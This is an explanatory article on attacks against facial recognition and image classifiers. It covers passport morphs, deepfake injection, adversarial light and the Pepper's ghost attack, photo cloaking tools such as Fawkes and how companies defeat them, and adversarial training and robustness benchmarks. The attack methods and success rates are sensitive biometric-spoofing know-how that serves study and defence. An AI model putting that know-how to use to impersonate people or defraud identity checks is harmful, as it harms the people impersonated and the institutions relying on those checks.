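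The masks attracted attention in autumn 2026. In forskning.no's *Ansiktsmasker kan true din digitale sikkerhet* (2026), an article NTNU produced and paid for, Raghavendra Ramachandra, one of the researchers, warns that many recognition systems will struggle with lifelike masks. Benchmark.pl's *Kominiarki wracają. Mogą oszukać systemy biometryczne* (2026) reported that nylon masks can mislead advanced systems and are cheaper and easier to get than silicone ones. The 2025 experiment supports only part of this, because it tested whether liveness detectors noticed the masks but didn't test whether a recogniser would match a mask to the person printed on it.

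### One passport photograph for two people

A morph is a single picture made from two people's faces. Suppose Ana applies for a passport with a blend of her face and Ben's. NIST notes that if the official accepts the photo, both of them can use the passport. The document is genuine, so looking for signs of forgery doesn't help.

Morphs exploit the same gap as the double matches described earlier, where an embedding halfway between Ana's and Ben's scored 0.72 against both. But blending two photographs doesn't reliably produce that halfway embedding. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) compared its own attack with 100 morphs made using a freely available program. Depending on the recogniser, 0% to 30% of the morphs matched both people, even at a lenient threshold that accepts one stranger in 20.

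Improved tools make morphs more convincing. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* covers a 2026 workshop of the European Association for Biometrics (EAB). Older programs line up the features of two faces and average them, which can leave visible flaws. Diffusion models, the type of AI behind many image generators, can avoid these flaws, and their morphs are the hardest to detect. Morphs also fool people. In one study, untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster, and teaching them about morphs helped only a little.

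Single-image detection looks for traces of blending in the submitted photograph. It is difficult because the software has nothing to compare the photograph with, and a false alarm means accusing an honest applicant. At the border, a camera can also take a live picture of the traveller. In an idealised case, the passport photograph's embedding is the average of two people's, $x_{\text{passport}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{\text{Ana}} + x_{\text{Ben}})$. If Ben is standing at the gate, then

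$$2x_{\text{passport}} - x_{\text{live}} = x_{\text{Ana}},$$

so removing Ben's contribution leaves somebody else's face. With an honest photograph, the same calculation would give back the traveller's own embedding. Real embeddings are much noisier than this, but the comparison gives differential detection information that one picture can't provide.

Detectors can still fail badly on morphs unlike those they trained on. Fitzsimmons and Czajka trained four detectors and tested them on their 100 morphs, at a setting meant to wrongly flag 3% of genuine photographs. Two caught every morph, one missed 40% and one missed all of them. Biometric Update reports that a Slovenian team got better results on unfamiliar morphs by training its detector on simulated traces of blending instead of finished morphs.

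Improving the matcher may help more against morphs than against photographs. Unlike a photograph of Ana, a morph contains only some of her features, so a more discriminating matcher could detect the difference. Early research by Annalisa Franco, of the University of Bologna, suggests that recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, although the morphs are improving too. A simpler remedy is for officials to take the photograph themselves. A workshop report by EAB (2026) notes that people renewing an identity document can often submit their own picture.

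### Video that never passed through the lens

In an injection attack, the system receives video that appears to come from its camera but doesn't. The video may be a deepfake, which is AI-generated footage of a real person. No printed photo or screen is held up to the lens, so the picture may not show paper edges or screen ripples. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) summarises a talk by Stephanie Schuckers and Chris Allgrove, specialists in biometric testing. Allgrove said that false video can enter in the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on the way from the app to the company's servers. Vendors disagree about how much of this route they are responsible for protecting.

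One defence is to check where the video came from. Another is to demand something the attacker couldn't have prepared. Schuckers described a check in which the phone's screen shows random shapes and the software looks for their reflections in the user's eyes. In a hypothetical version with four possible shapes and a sequence of six, a prepared video would have the right reflections once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. An attacker would have to generate the reflections live, which is harder but may become feasible.

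A deepfake can look convincing to a person without matching its target in a face matcher. Schuckers's laboratory compared two face-swapping apps and found that every frame from one matched the target, while no frame from the other did, even though its video looked good at a glance. She also found that most of the fakes in the datasets that developers use to train detectors didn't match their targets. A detector's high score on those datasets is therefore weak evidence that it would catch the fakes that get past a matcher.

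In the BixeLab test that HyperVerge passed, the laboratory also made 630 injection attempts, including deepfakes and face swaps, and the product rejected them all. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) describes an eight-month study in which two security researchers found at least one way past each of eight financial apps and five biometric toolkits for Android phones. These were different products, and the researchers could keep looking until something worked, whereas a laboratory runs a fixed set of attacks and counts the successes. The researchers' result shows that weaknesses exist, but not how often an ordinary fraudster would find them.

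### What adding checks gains

Impostors and genuine users both have to pass every stage. If a liveness check accepts a share $a$ of fakes and the matcher then accepts a share $m$ of those, the attack succeeds with probability $a \times m$. If the two stages independently reject shares $b$ and $f$ of genuine users, the system wrongly rejects a share $1-(1-b)(1-f)$ of them.

For the T-shirts, $m$ was about 0.99. Adding the best of the earlier liveness checks, at its equal error rate of 12.5%, would cut the attack's success rate from 99% to about 12%, but would also turn away at least one genuine user in eight. With five independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would rise to 48%, so limiting the number of attempts would matter almost as much as the check. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, since a fake that fails once will probably fail again for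 the same reason.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that a fake that passes the liveness check is no more likely than any other to pass the matcher. But an attacker can look for one that passes both. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* with AdvColor, a method that uses a printed photograph and coloured light. Their target system checked for spoofs, then picture quality, then a match. They used only the spoof detector's yes-or-no answers to search for a colour of light that would make it classify the photograph as a live face. They simulated varying conditions during the search, as Athalye and colleagues had done with the turtle.

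The lit photographs fooled the spoof detector more than 96% of the time and the whole system 88% of the time. The light acts as an adversarial example against the detector, while the photograph passes the matcher as it normally would. A liveness check built from a trained network can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial examples, like any other trained network. The study focused on one established detector design and left out newer ones built to handle unfamiliar conditions, so the 88% figure may not apply to current products.

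Fitzsimmons and Czajka's Ghost Attack, from October 2026, targets the matcher, the liveness check and the morph check together, without computing a pattern for any of them. It borrows a nineteenth-century stage illusion, Pepper's ghost, in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it seems to stand among the actors. The glass sits between the camera and the attacker's face and reflects another person's face from a tablet. The camera records a mixture:

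$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\, I_{\text{own}} + R\, I_{\text{ghost}}$$

The researchers estimate that their glass reflected about 9% of the light, so $R$ is 0.09. If the tablet is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, the two faces contribute about equally to the picture.

The experiment tested 100 faces against five open recognisers. The table shows how often a frame matched the projected person, and how often it matched someone who was in neither picture.

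| Recogniser | Projected person (1 stranger in 100 passes) | Projected person (1 stranger in 20 passes) | Uninvolved person (1 stranger in 20 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 6.7% | 25.3% |

Fitzsimmons and Czajka report a success rate of up to 33% for ArcFace, but most of those matches were to uninvolved people. Only 6.7% were to the person being impersonated, hardly more than the 5% of strangers who would match at that threshold anyway. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l are better evidence of impersonation. At the stricter threshold, at least one frame matched the projected person in 22% and 27% of the videos respectively, which could be enough if a system accepts a single matching frame. Even that threshold is thousands of times more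 lenient than the false match rate of one in a million that NIST uses in its evaluations.

The evidence against the liveness checks is weaker. Three of them accepted between 80% and 96% of the frames with a strong ghost. But Fitzsimmons and Czajka had filmed faces on a laptop screen instead of live people, which a working liveness check should reject, and the same three checks accepted 90% to 95% of the frames with no ghost. Two of the three rejected more frames with the ghost than without it. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that live volunteers would have given the same results, but the checks were already failing before the ghost was added.

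## Ways of defeating facial recognition that stopped working

Since 2010, several methods of hiding from facial recognition have lost most of their effect. Developers defeated some of them deliberately and others as a side effect of building better recognisers.

### Make-up against older face detectors

CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey introduced in 2010, combines bold make-up with asymmetric hair. It is meant to stop software from finding a face in the picture, which would leave nothing to match.

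Many face detectors of that time followed a design that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. The software slides a window across the picture and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. In most photographs of a face from the front, the strip across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below, and the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes. Suppose the eye strip has an average brightness of 80, the cheeks have 140, and one test requires the cheeks to be brighter by at least 30 (invented numbers). Pale paint around the eyes and dark shapes on the cheeks might change the averages to 115 and 110, and the face would fail the test.

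The detector runs its tests in stages and discards a window as soon as the window fails one. This saves time because most windows contain no face, but it also means that small drops in the pass rate at each stage compound. If each of 20 stages independently passes 99.5% of faces, about 90% of faces get through them all. If make-up lowers the pass rate at each stage to 90%, only 12% do.

Newer detectors cope better because they are deep neural networks that combine many cues from the whole head into one score, so a clear jaw and hairline can make up for a missing dark strip. Their training pictures also include people with sunglasses, hair across the face or their heads turned, so a network that needed every light and dark patch in its usual place would do badly in training. Learning from examples doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because Viola and Jones's software also used examples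 to choose its rectangles.

The evidence that better architectures and training data defeated CV Dazzle is mostly indirect. In the T-shirt study, detectors usually found the wearer's own face even behind a face mask, and in the face-paint study, random patterns lowered recognition accuracy only slightly. Architectures and data improved together, so it's hard to say which mattered more. Neither change stops an attacker from computing a new pattern against a modern network, as researchers have done with make-up. People also notice CV Dazzle immediately, which was a drawback even before the software improved.

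### Surgical masks

A surgical mask hides far more of the face than make-up does, and in 2020 the pandemic made masks common almost everywhere. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms submitted to NIST before the pandemic. They used software to draw masks on photographs of travellers entering the United States, then compared these with unmasked photographs from applications for immigration benefits.

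At a threshold that let through one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms missed about 0.3% of true matches when people wore no mask. When masks reached nearly to the eyes and covered about 70% of the face, they missed about 5%. Some other algorithms went from missing fewer than 1% without masks to missing between 20% and 50% with them. Masks usually lowered the false match rate slightly, so they didn't help impostors.

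Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. The table shows how much masks increased the median algorithm's rate of missed matches.

| Top edge of the mask | Algorithms from before the pandemic | Algorithms submitted since mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
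| Over the nose, as people usually wear it | about 25 times | about 20 times |
| Near the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |

The median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for the newer algorithms, and some developers cut their miss rates by as much as a factor of ten. But with the largest masks, even the best algorithms had miss rates of about 5%, and some otherwise strong new ones had rates between 10% and 40%. Ngan and colleagues judged that recognition of masked faces had become as accurate as the best algorithms had been on unmasked faces in mid-2017.

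NIST didn't know which developers had designed their software with masks in mind, but a tenfold improvement within months suggests that some had, and Ngan and colleagues interpret it that way. They describe a possible system that would first check for a mask and, if either picture had one, compare only the area around the eyes. This defence is specific to masks. Developers can make better use of the area around the eyes, but they can't recover the features a mask covers, because it removes information instead of misleading the network.

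Masks also made it easier for impostors to pass. When both pictures showed a masked face, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold, probably because the masks look alike. A gate set to admit one stranger in 100,000 would then admit between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, avoided the problem.

These tests used plain, digitally drawn masks and travellers who were mostly facing the camera, and they compared only two pictures at a time. They are therefore weak evidence of how well a street camera could pick a masked passer-by out of a large gallery of faces.

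### The long record of accuracy tests

Turning away from the camera was once a good way to avoid a match. NIST found that by 2019 the best algorithms could match a side view to a frontal photograph about as accurately as the best algorithms of around 2010 matched two frontal photographs. Developers had replaced older methods with deep neural networks and trained them on much larger collections of faces. This improved recognition under most conditions, so they didn't need a separate defence against people who look away.

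NIST reported that facial recognition accuracy rose far more between 2013 and 2018 than between 2010 and 2013. By 2018, at least 28 developers had an algorithm that beat the best one from late 2013.

Some of the figures for later years come from the trade press. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a result for the Japanese company NEC. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* repeats Idemia's own account of its August 2026 results, which includes a relative improvement but no error rate. The March 2026 figure is the one-to-one result that the Federation of American Scientists reported.

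| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Search of 12 million people, good portraits | Best algorithms' error rate below 0.2% |
| 2019 | Search of 12 million people, right person ranked first | Best algorithms' miss rate close to 0.1% |
| July 2024 | Search with false alarms limited to one in 1,000 | NEC missed 0.15% |
| March 2026 | One-to-one comparison of mugshots, one false match in a million | Best algorithm missed 0.2% |
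| August 2026 | Search of visa and border photographs | Idemia's errors more than 40% below those of its 2025 entry |

The later tests in the table are stricter, so the figures don't show that progress stopped in 2019. For the 2019 figure, an algorithm succeeded if it ranked the right person first, however low the score. In the 2024 test, the score also had to pass a threshold that photos of different people rarely reach. The threshold matters in practice because in 2019 at least 5% of images produced true matches with scores too low to distinguish from false ones, so a person had to decide.

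Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that an algorithm from ROC, an American company, missed just under 0.001 percent of matches in a gallery of 1.6 million. NIST writes its rates as fractions, so the real figure is probably just under 0.1 percent.

The test pictures have changed too. NIST (2021) removed some, mostly side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person, and every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result. Removing them makes sense in a test of ordinary accuracy, since a face on a T-shirt usually isn't the wearer's, but an attacker might choose such a picture. All the figures in the table measure average-case error, and a company could halve its error rate without making an attack designed to fool its system any less likely to succeed.

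### Cloaking photographs before posting them

By early 2020, Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and built a system that could recognise millions of people. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a free program to interfere with such systems. It makes small changes, called a cloak, to a person's photographs before the person posts them. These changes are meant to corrupt the system's stored picture of the person, so that it later fails to recognise their unaltered face on camera.

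Suppose Ana wants to post her holiday photographs. Fawkes picks a group of other people at random from a public collection and selects the one whose embeddings are least like hers. Then, for each of her photographs $x$, it takes a photograph $x_T$ of that person and computes a change $\delta$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \text{Dist}\big(f(x_T),\, f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < \rho$$

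Here $f$ is an embedding network and Dist is the distance between two embeddings. The size of the change, $|\delta|$, is an estimate of how different the two pictures look to a person, and $\rho$ is its upper limit. Ana's photographs look ordinary to her friends, but the company's network gives the photographs embeddings close to the other person's. The company then stores Ana's name with the wrong embedding.

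A street camera photographs Ana's real face. In an invented example, the new picture would score 0.65 against an uncloaked photograph of her but scores only 0.10 against the cloaked ones. With a threshold of 0.40, the system finds no match. A system that always names the closest person would name someone else, perhaps a stranger whose stored picture scores 0.15. This error depends on having other people in the database. When Shan and colleagues used a system with only two people in its database, cloaking worked 68% of the time, but with more than six it worked over 99% of the time.

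Ana doesn't know which network the company uses, and a cloak computed on one ordinary network often moved the embedding only slightly in another. The researchers solved this by computing cloaks on networks that had undergone adversarial training, because changes that affect such a network tend to affect others too. With these "robust" cloaks, the systems failed to recognise the person in 95% to 100% of new photographs, even when they used a different network from the one the cloak was computed on.

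Shan and colleagues also tested three commercial services with photographs of one of the researchers. They uploaded 50 pictures to each service and then asked it to identify that researcher in 32 uncloaked ones. The table shows how often each service failed.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
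| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect score on three products came from tests of a single face, using the services as they were in 2020.

Valeriia Cherepanova and colleagues at the University of Maryland released a similar tool in January 2021. It computes its changes using several recognisers at once. *LowKey* (2021) describes the tool as highly effective against commercial services, but warns that it doesn't always protect people and that a specially designed system might get around it. The researchers also suspect that fooling the best recognisers requires visible changes to the picture.

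In early 2021, some of the Fawkes team's cloaked pictures stopped fooling Microsoft's Azure service. Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a copy of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes Emily Wenger of the Fawkes team as saying, "We don't know what happened." Microsoft might have changed its algorithm, or the system might have learned from the many cloaked pictures that users had uploaded. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026) says the researchers reported evidence that Microsoft's system had undergone adversarial training against Fawkes, a stronger claim than Wenger's. Wenger called the contest a "cat-and-mouse arms race", and in April 2021 the team released an update that fooled Azure again.

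Even in 2020, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, disputed that Fawkes worked on his system. According to Cape Towner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020), he repeated a reporter's test on Clearview's app and said that the cloaking did not interfere. He had an interest in saying so, but the result is plausible because Fawkes can't remove pictures that a company has already collected.

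### A published photograph can't be updated

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that there is no arms race between people who cloak their photographs and facial recognition companies, because only the companies can keep adapting. Once a company has copied Ana's cloaked photograph, she can't change that copy, but the company can keep trying new recognisers on it. Faces change slowly, so a picture of her at 20 can still identify her at 30.

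Ana's cloak therefore has to fool every recogniser that the company tries, while the company needs only one that the cloak doesn't fool. If the chance of such a recogniser appearing is $q$ in each year, independently of other years, then

$$P(\text{Ana is still protected after } T \text{ years}) = (1-q)^T.$$

If $q$ is 20%, her chance of still being protected after ten years is about 11%. An updated cloak protects only the pictures she posts afterwards, so the company can ignore those and rely on the old ones.

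The researchers tested two ways a company could defeat cloaking, using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's "posted" pictures, and the system then tried to name that person in uncloaked ones. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities.

The quicker way is to build a defence against the specific tool. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so a company can run them on any collection of faces and train its recogniser to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each picture similar embeddings. Before this training, one recogniser failed on 8% of pictures of unprotected people and on 55% to 77% of pictures of people who had used a cloak. After it, people who had used a cloak were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This is much easier than making a network robust in general, because the cloaks are fixed and can't be changed to counter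 the training.

A company can also detect the cloaks. A classifier trained on pictures of 25 people detected 99.8% of cloaked pictures of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. The company could then discard those pictures and keep the rest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that police might take an interest in people who use such tools.

The slower way to defeat these tools is to wait for better recognisers. The table shows whether each tool still substantially protected people against recognisers whose developers had not tried to counter it. Version 0.3 of Fawkes dates from July 2020 and version 1.0 from April 2021.

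| Recogniser | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes |
| MagFace (March 2021) | No | No | Yes |
| CLIP, adapted to faces (January 2021) | No | No | No |

In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' tests, the first version of Fawkes worked only against WebFace, the network it had used to compute its cloaks. Shan and colleagues' own results were far better, possibly because the two teams tested different kinds of system. Shan and colleagues mostly trained a final layer to choose from a fixed list of people, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues looked for the nearest stored embedding, which is closer to how large systems work.

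The table is weaker evidence that cloaks stop working over time than it first appears. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. In those cases, the cloak failed because it transferred poorly to a recogniser that already existed but that it hadn't been designed for.

An experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues on ordinary object classifiers tests the effect of time more directly. They used PGD to compute adversarial examples against four leading networks from around 2015, then tried them on networks from later years. The examples fooled other networks from the same period but had almost no effect on much later ones. But the researchers stress that CLIP, one of the later networks, is still vulnerable to adversarial examples and that someone could design a new cloak to fool it.

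A company can counter cloaking without giving up accuracy. The adapted CLIP was more resistant to cloaks but slightly less accurate than the best recognisers on ordinary pictures, so the researchers ran MagFace first and used the adapted CLIP only when MagFace's best match had a low score. This happened for fewer than 2% of uncloaked pictures. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and still recognised most people who had used a cloak.

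Even a perfect cloak would help few people, because most already have ordinary photographs online. One uncloaked picture among the stored ones was enough to break the protection, because a system that looks for the nearest stored picture needs only one good match. Shan and colleagues had reported over 80% protection when half the stored pictures were uncloaked, but this required adding a decoy identity to the database. A company could also use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools existed.

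All of these experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs with the faces already cropped, and only one person used a cloak at a time. A real company's messier data might make its task harder, but the argument about who moves last doesn't depend on those details.

The tools' developers have conceded part of the argument. *LowKey* had already warned about specially designed systems. Wenger and other members of the Fawkes team have since acknowledged that faces barely change over an adult's life, so a company can keep trying until it succeeds. They still disagree with Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who think that only legislation can help, and that cloaking may leave people worse off by encouraging them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Wenger said in 2021 that companies would find loopholes in any regulation, and that tools like Fawkes give people some power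 in the meantime. The team last updated Fawkes in May 2022, when it had more than 840,000 downloads, according to BGR. Recognisers have kept changing in the more than four years since.

Another approach is to make photographs useless for training. Daniel Ma of Deakin University and his colleagues alter a picture so that a network learns nothing from it, and they say developers can't train against these "unlearnable examples". But a company like Clearview doesn't need to train on Ana's face, because a recogniser trained on other people can compute an embedding from her photograph and store it.

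### When the attacker moves last

When the attacker instead changes the picture that a system is trying to identify, the operator has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can design something to beat it, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out. For example, once a bank has installed a particular recogniser at a particular threshold, a fraudster can keep changing an image until it works. The bank can update its software, but by then the fraudster may already have succeeded.

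This advantage can disappear if someone keeps the picture. Suppose a person walks past a street camera in make-up designed to fool the recogniser in use that day. If the operator stores the footage for five years, it can search the footage again with every recogniser released in that time. One of them may identify the person despite the make-up, as with Ana's cloaked photographs.

| Situation | Who can adapt last | Who needs only one success |
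|---|---|---|
| Cloaked photograph posted online | The company that copied it | The company |
| Designed glasses at a door that allows repeated attempts | The attacker | The attacker |
| Designed make-up in stored street footage | The camera's operator | The operator |
| Blended photograph in a ten-year passport | The border authority | The attacker |

In the passport case, each side has one of these advantages. The fraudster can't change the photograph after the passport is issued, while border authorities can keep improving their morph detectors until the passport expires. But if the fraudster only needs to cross the border once, improvements made after that crossing are too late. Someone hiding from a face search engine, by contrast, remains at risk because a better recogniser can expose them at any later time.

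## Training a model to resist attack, and what it costs

A developer who must choose a defence before the attacker acts can use adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training so that it learns to resist. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call this one of the most effective defences on standard benchmarks in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network misclassifies almost every small photograph. The best adversarially trained networks classify nearly three quarters correctly under the same attack, but they usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks do.

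### Training on the worst version of each picture

Mądry and colleagues express the aim as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. In the outer problem, the developer chooses parameters $\theta$ that keep this highest loss as low as possible on average. If the attacker cannot change anything, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

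With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one training step on a photograph of a cat goes like this:

1. The software shifts every colour value by a random amount of up to 8 brightness levels.
2. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, moves each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any total change above 8 levels. It does this seven times.
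3. It gives the network the altered picture with the correct label, "cat", and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

The third stage holds the altered picture fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which picture produces the highest loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily anyway.

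Each attack step takes one pass forwards and one backwards through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Seven attack steps and one update therefore take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. With the ten attack steps in Huang and colleagues' recipe, training takes about eleven times as much. The developer can't prepare the altered pictures once and reuse them, because the parameters keep changing and old attacks stop being the worst ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training.

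Training with a single attack step (FGSM) takes much less computation, but it can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a budget of 4/255 reached 87.9% clean accuracy and 61.6% robust accuracy. With a budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was still 74.6%, but robust accuracy was zero. The network had learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that one step produces, and other changes of the same size still fooled it. A developer who checked only clean accuracy, or tested only with FGSM, might not notice the failure.

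Developers can still use attacks that need little computation for most of the training. Wang and colleagues trained mainly on shrunken pictures with one attack step, then finished with a short period on full-sized pictures with three steps. Using three steps throughout doubled the computation in the first stage and left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5%.

### Defences that hid the gradient

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can spoil the gradient without making the network any harder to fool. Suppose a developer takes an undefended classifier and multiplies all its final scores by 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier gives every picture the same label as before, and every adversarial example still works. But if "cat" used to lead "dog" by 0.2, it now leads by 200, and the probability assigned to "dog" is about $e^{-200}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic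 rounds to zero. The computed loss and its gradient are then also zero, so PGD leaves the picture at its starting point, and a tester who doesn't check for this problem will report misleadingly high robust accuracy.

Real defences hide the gradient in less obvious ways. If the software rounds each pixel before classifying the image, the score changes in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. If it adds random noise, the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it.

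Attackers can get around each of these defenses. They can keep the rounding when computing the score and ignore it when computing the gradient, much as Xu and colleagues did with a printer. They can counter random noise by averaging the gradient over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. Huang and colleagues retested an earlier noise-based classifier this way, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially. An attacker can also compute the image on a different model, or search using only the scores.

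RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, includes several defences that fared badly. In one from 2020, each layer keeps only its strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture alters which signals are kept, so the gradient is a poor guide for an attacker. A standard set of attacks reduced this network's robust accuracy to 18.5%, and repeating a search that needs no gradient reduced it to 7.4%. An attack designed for this defence reduced a different network that used it to 0.16%. Three other defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3%.

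### A standard attack and a public ranking

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Testers should adapt the attack to the defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each has run until it stops improving. Adapting an attack takes skill, and researchers have little incentive to break their own defence.

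AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, automates the rest. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can choose weak ones by accident, and counts a picture as robust only if it survives all four:

- A version of PGD that raises the ordinary loss and adjusts its own step size.
- The same method aimed at particular wrong classes, with a different loss.
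- A search for the smallest change that makes the network give a chosen wrong label.
- Square Attack, which alters random squares of the picture and keeps the alterations that help. It uses only the scores, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

The different loss in the second attack deals with the multiplied scores above. In its simplest form, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

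where $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the result doesn't change.

A stronger attack can greatly lower a model's measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench lists 44.0% under AutoAttack for a network from their paper. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published figures were often more than 10 points too high.

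RobustBench ranks each network by the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has produced on it, and also lists the network's AutoAttack result. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimization when classifying a picture, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of resources.

AutoAttack can still give misleading results. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, seemed to improve several leading networks. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten).

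| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

The adaptive attack computed the gradient using a smoother version of MeanSparse. It erased the apparent gain in all three cases and left each network slightly worse than it was without the add-on. The losses are small because adversarial training had already made the networks robust.

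### How robust the best networks are

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench was still one from 2024, with 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. An attacker with full knowledge of this network can make it misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Its developers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the robust figure comes from AutoAttack, and the adaptive attack later lowered it.

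During training, a model's robustness on new pictures can start to fall even while its training loss is still improving. Huang and colleagues found that synthetic images help with this problem. They generated the images with a diffusion model and also trained the classifier to imitate that model's internal signals, which improved both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets they tried.

Researchers usually test ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a ResNet and Swin-L, a type of transformer, from a sample of 1,000 pictures. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 pictures.

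| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

The two figures for Swin-L are compatible, since a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. ViT-g/14 is the only network in the table trained on more than a billion images from the web, so its lead doesn't show that its design is better.

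### What resistance costs on ordinary pictures

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel looked up that accuracy for the 186 networks on RobustBench. For about half of them, nobody had published a figure for the exact design, so he used the figure for a closely related design.

| Test | Networks | Average loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
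|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

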